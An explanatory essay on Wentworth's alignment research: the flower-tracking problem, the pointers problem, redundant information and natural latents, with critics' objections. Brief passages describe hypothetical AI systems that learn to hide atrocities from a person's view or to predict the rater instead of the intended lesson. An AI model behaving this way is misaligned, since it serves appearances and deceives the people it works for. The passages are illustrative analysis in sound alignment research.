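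The other results are more mixed. On Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum to one another, the most common solution treated whichever balls were moving as the object, so the object jumped from one end of the row to the other. This matches one way people see the toy, but not the way they count balls. On the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with a single moving point, the algorithm labeled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other. In a simulated cell, it separated the nucleus from the membrane, but gave the membrane a new label when it developed moving appendages. Wentworth requires the program to keep tracking the same flower as it blooms, and this algorithm might well label the opening bud as a different object.

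A blanket also differs from Wentworth's summary because it has to capture everything that passes between the inside and the outside, while the summary needs only the information that survives to a distance. In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, an experiment on linear systems, Wentworth found that the summary of a region had noticeably fewer dimensions than the region's edge had variables. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm finds whichever blanket fits the data best, so users can't specify which object they mean. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) objects to this for product design, where the designer wants the surface that makes a cup work rather than the most statistically natural one.

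*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) offers some direct evidence about how quickly information fades around a moving object. It studied simulated spots of chemical activity that grow, divide, compete and die. The average concentration inside a spot shared about 0.11 bits with the average in a ring just outside. Knowing the concentrations at the spot's edge reduced this to 0.09 bits. Knowing the flow of chemicals across the edge raised it to 0.19, because the flow depends on both sides, so fixing it ties one to the other. Making the inside independent of what lay beyond required knowing a band of surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius.

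This fits Wentworth's picture of a noisy zone between an object and the far-away variables, at least for a single average measured inside each spot. It also suggests that the zone can be as wide as the object's radius, which would leave the edge of a flower very loosely defined. Pearson first had to locate the spots by the concentration of one chemical, which is similar to locating a flower by the density definition that Wentworth rejected.

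## From the flower to human values and natural latents

The flower problem assumes that the simulation is correct, that the flower exists, and that the user has drawn a line around it. Later in 2020, in *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth wrote about a harder problem about human values, which makes none of these assumptions. He took the name from posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, though he wasn't certain that Demski meant the same thing by it. He didn't present the post as a sequel to the flower post, but the two share an author and a subject.

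### Values and the happiness of ghosts

People care about the world itself as well as their impressions of it. Someone who wants other people to be happy wants them to actually be happy, including strangers they will never meet. A stranger's happiness is a latent variable. Wentworth's simplified human is an agent that maximizes expected utility, where the utility depends mostly on such variables.

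An AI system that served only the agent's estimates would go wrong. Suppose it shows a person pictures of several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide that doesn't appear in the pictures, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. When mass graves do appear, usually in pictures of news broadcasts, the person ranks the world low. The system may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

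Aiming at the real values of the variables instead doesn't work when a variable corresponds to nothing in the world. For example, a person may want ghosts to actually be happy, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to their happiness. Wentworth therefore defines the pointers problem as finding which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model of it correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model. A solution also has to explain what "correspond" means.

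If the system uses the person's model, it predicts badly because of that model's mistakes, but if it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about. Wentworth told Filan that the inputs to human values can't be quantum fields, since the world was made of quantum fields long before any human model included them.

The flower problem is an easy case of this. "This flower" is a variable in the gardener's model, and the list of molecules S(t) would be the function of the low-level model that corresponds to it. The drawing also picks out which object is meant. Even when an AI system has a concept that matches a human one, something has to single out that concept from all the others in the system, and for a concept like happiness, nobody can do this by drawing a line around it.

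Discussion in early 2021 separated several other difficulties that share the name. A plan may affect more things than a person can evaluate, so the person's judgement must be extended somehow. A system may need to aim at human values before it has a full description of them, which is possible in principle because "cooperate with these people" is a much shorter goal than a list of everything they want. And a system that learns from feedback may learn to predict the person giving it, which scores equally well, instead of learning what that person was trying to teach. The flower task avoids all of these difficulties because it only requires locating the object.

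### Doubts about "pointing"

In an online exchange in July 2020, a reader questioned whether "pointing" was the right way to think about values. The reader had once treated the phrase "human values" as if it pointed to a physical object, but had come to see this as a mistake, because people can have a label for something that doesn't exist. On this view, a theory should work tolerably well without a precise notion of human values.

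Wentworth replied that most words do refer to something. An isolated group of people living among trees would still come up with a word for "tree". As a test, he proposed putting two people in separate, identical rooms and asking each to point to the thing that a word names. If they consistently choose the same thing, the word refers to a pattern in the world.

He also relied on how quickly children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. But if an image contains a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible images into apples and non-apples, and choosing among them by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. So babies must begin with strong expectations about what sorts of things have names. This supports the idea that people share concepts, but it doesn't show that an AI system would share them, since people's concepts could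 also match because their brains are similar.

The reader asked whether an acorn, a seedling, or a log without its bark counts as a tree. Wentworth answered that a precise concept can still have fuzzy edges. For example, a bell curve with mean 3.55 and variance 2.08 is exactly specified, but nobody can be sure whether a point far out in its tail belongs to it. The reader was not persuaded, and suggested that a person who sometimes calls a log a tree and sometimes doesn't may be using two concepts.

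The two-room test works well for the flower, because two people who saw it yesterday can both point to it today. Wentworth admitted that human values are too abstract for that exact test, but he thought there was enough similar evidence that they exist. The flower is therefore a better model for the part of the problem about physical objects than for the part about what people want.

### From distance to redundancy

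Wentworth's mathematics developed separately from this debate. The flower criterion used information at a distance, and *The Telephone Theorem* later described what carries the information that survives as it passes through successive layers around an object. If M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on are the layers, there must be some quantity that anyone could calculate from one layer or from the next with the same result:

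fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. The layers can be successive moments as well as shells of air. In a sealed box of gas, the energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same from one moment to the next, so they carry the information that lasts.

The equation need only hold in the limit, which matters for noisy things like flowers. Information can last through imperfect copying if enough copies carry it. Suppose someone cuts a string to match another, with a typical error of 1 mm, then copies the copy, and so on. After ten copies the typical error is about 3 mm, and it keeps growing. If each string instead serves as the pattern for two new ones, there are 1,024 strings after ten rounds, and their average length is typically only 1 mm from the original. Further rounds add almost nothing to that error, because the mistakes in so many strings cancel out.

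The result depends on the direction of the layers. For the example flower with three visible bits and 1,000 hidden ones, shells of air carry 3 bits outward, while successive moments in the flower's life carry all 1,003 forward. Wentworth removed this dependence in his February 2022 post *Abstractions as Redundant Information* by looking for information that is present in many places at once, such as a gear's speed of rotation. A patch of about a hundred atoms anywhere on the gear gives a reasonable estimate of the speed, and anyone who knows the speed can predict the average motion of every other patch.

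He made the idea precise with a procedure called *resampling*. It starts with a value for every variable, then repeatedly picks one variable, discards its value, and draws a new one using the probabilities implied by the other variables. Whatever the final values still reveal about the starting values after many repetitions is redundant information, since the remaining variables must have stored it each time one was discarded. Given all of this information, parts of the system that are far enough apart become independent, whichever direction "far" is measured in.

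In the example, the procedure keeps all 1,003 bits. Discarding the flower at time 0 loses no information, because its hidden bits can be restored from the flower at time 1, which has the same ones. But this result depends on the hidden bits staying exactly the same. If each hidden bit has a 1% chance of changing between the two times, each resampling has a 1% chance of flipping it. After 200 resamplings of the two flowers in turn, the bit matches its starting value only 51% of the time, barely better than a guess. With unlimited resampling, the procedure would treat a flower that preserved 99% of its structure as if it had preserved none.

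Wentworth knew about this problem. In his example of measuring one stick many times, the length drifts more slowly the more measurements there are. He therefore assumed infinitely many variables to get exact results. He considered it "basically proven" that small summaries are enough to describe what matters far away, but noted that he had not yet addressed how small they are.

Critics objected to this in 2023, pointing out that the size of the summaries was what needed to be proved, and Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. They also objected to the infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at unlimited distance leaves out most everyday concepts. One critic had tried and failed to find a version of the theorem that would apply to windows, of which there are only finitely many. Wentworth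 conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

### Natural latents

The most recent version of the theory works with as few as two variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that may explain what the two parts have in common. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

The first is *mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.

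P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is *redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

In a gas that has settled to a steady temperature, a thermometer in either of two well-separated portions gives the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one portion gives no further information about those in the other, so the temperature also mediates between the two portions.

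The main theorem concerns translation between two minds, Alice and Bob. Both predict X₁ and X₂ with the same probabilities, but they may use different latent variables to do so. Each latent variable must account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice can calculate her latent from any latent Bob might use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

A natural latent is enough because X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's latent, and Bob's latent must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Bob's latent must therefore contain Alice's. The reverse holds because Bob can always choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Either choice works, since knowing one part completely leaves nothing for it to share with the other. If Alice can translate from both choices, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine her latent on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

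The theorem allows for errors, which answers much of the complaint about infinite limits. If its conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell worked through a case in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. The redundancy error is about 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias must determine Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

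### The flower as a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss the flower, so applying their conditions to it requires interpretation. Their closest example is a system whose state has two parts. Over some period, one part almost certainly stays the same, while the other drifts until it no longer depends on its starting value. The part that stays the same is approximately a natural latent between the system's states at the start and end of the period.

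Let X₁ be the example flower at place A at time 0, and X₂ the flower at place B at time 1. The 1,003 bits they share form a natural latent, because all of them can be recovered from either X₁ or X₂ and nothing else connects the two. The 1,000 hidden bits alone would not mediate between X₁ and X₂, since the flowers would still have the same shape. This latent is a reasonable candidate for what makes X₁ and X₂ the same flower.

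The summary f(X) in the 2020 criterion is also a natural latent, but between different parts of the world. If X₁ is the flower's whole history and X₂ is the distant observer's record, they share only the three-bit shape. If all three variables are considered together (the flower at each time and the record), no natural latent exists, because mediation requires the hidden bits and the record doesn't reveal them. So the information the flower shares with itself over time and the information it shares with an observer are two different variables, and the 2020 criterion used the second to find a boundary that preserves the first.

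The approximate theorem also works for a flower that changes slightly. If each hidden bit has a 1% chance of changing between the two times, the redundancy error is about 81 bits. Bob's latent then leaves at most 162 of Alice's 1,003 bits uncertain. This guarantee is useful, even though the same flower lost everything under unlimited resampling.

This reading suggests a simple way to find the flower at time 1 by looking for the region that shares the most information with the original. B shares 1,003 bits, a second flower with the same shape shares 3, and the air now at A shares none. But a larger region never shares less than a smaller one inside it, so the entire garden shares at least as much as B. The rule therefore needs a penalty for size or complexity, as the 2020 criterion did. A perfect copy of the flower would also share 1,003 bits.

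### Who divides the world into parts?

The larger difficulty is that Alice and Bob must already agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption, and usually picture the two parts as separated in space or time. Almost any two separated portions of a gas will do, but when a flower moves, choosing B as the second part requires knowing where the flower went, which the program was supposed to work out.

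Suppose Bob instead compares A at time 0 with A at time 1. The flower has left A by time 1, so his two parts have nothing in common, and he can explain them with a latent variable that contains no information. He has predicted nothing incorrectly, but Alice can't recover any of her 1,003 bits from his latent. The theorem doesn't apply because he and Alice divided the garden differently.

Comparing the entire garden at time 0 with the entire garden at time 1 would avoid having to locate the flower. If the garden holds the original flower and one lookalike with the same shape but its own hidden bits, the natural latent has 2,003 bits and includes everything about the original flower, mixed in with everything about the other one. Any reversible scrambling of those bits meets the two conditions equally well, so the conditions don't determine which bits belong to which flower.

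Critics had raised versions of both problems in 2023. One objection was that information theory ignores how a mind stores what it knows. A message encrypted with a code that nobody can break in practice can still contain all the information in the original, but it is useless to a reader. Two minds might therefore have "the same" concept in Wentworth's sense and be unable to translate it. Wentworth agreed entirely and called this the main thing he was working on at the time. The 2025 theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but puts no limit on how hard it is to compute.

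The critics also showed that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of its midpoint, either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the displacement from one particle to the other. The displacement doesn't reveal the side, so under this description the side is no longer redundant.

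Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, because things interact directly only with what is near them. He thought it made little sense to combine distant patches of space and time into one variable. The critics remained doubtful, since the centre of mass is an ordinary variable that can do this. Even if Wentworth is right, locality provides only small patches. Someone still has to decide which patches at one time belong with which at another, and the correct grouping for a moving flower or a glider varies from case to case.

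A related complaint was that the approach is circular. Wentworth treats the properties of a window as whatever one could reconstruct from other windows after forgetting everything about that one, which seems to require already knowing which other things are windows. The same worry applies to the flower over time. Its lasting structure is whatever one could reconstruct from the flower at other moments, but one must already be able to find the flower at those moments.

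### Bluey and Fido

The distinction between an individual and its kind has received little attention in this work. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, posted in June 2026 by someone studying natural latents, objects that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, teacups, biased coins and trees, and that there is too much hand-waving between the mathematics and the examples. The post proposes a standard set of concepts for testing each new piece of theory, much as programmers run the same tests after every change to their code.

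The list pairs balls in general with a particular ball called Bluey, and dogs in general with a particular dog called Fido. It also includes oranges, an enclosed gas, monogamy and consciousness. Readers suggested adding honesty and chairs. The reader who suggested chairs doubted that they are a natural concept, since stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

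In the example, two flowers of one variety might share only the three bits of shape, which are a natural latent across the two plants. One flower has 1,003 bits in common between two times. The same mathematics can describe the variety, by comparing separate plants, and the individual, by comparing one plant at different times. A program that compares only separate plants will learn the variety and miss the individual, as clustering does.

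So far the test suite is a list of concepts, with no calculations for any of them. It also leaves out parts and wholes for now, so it has no case like the flower's petal.
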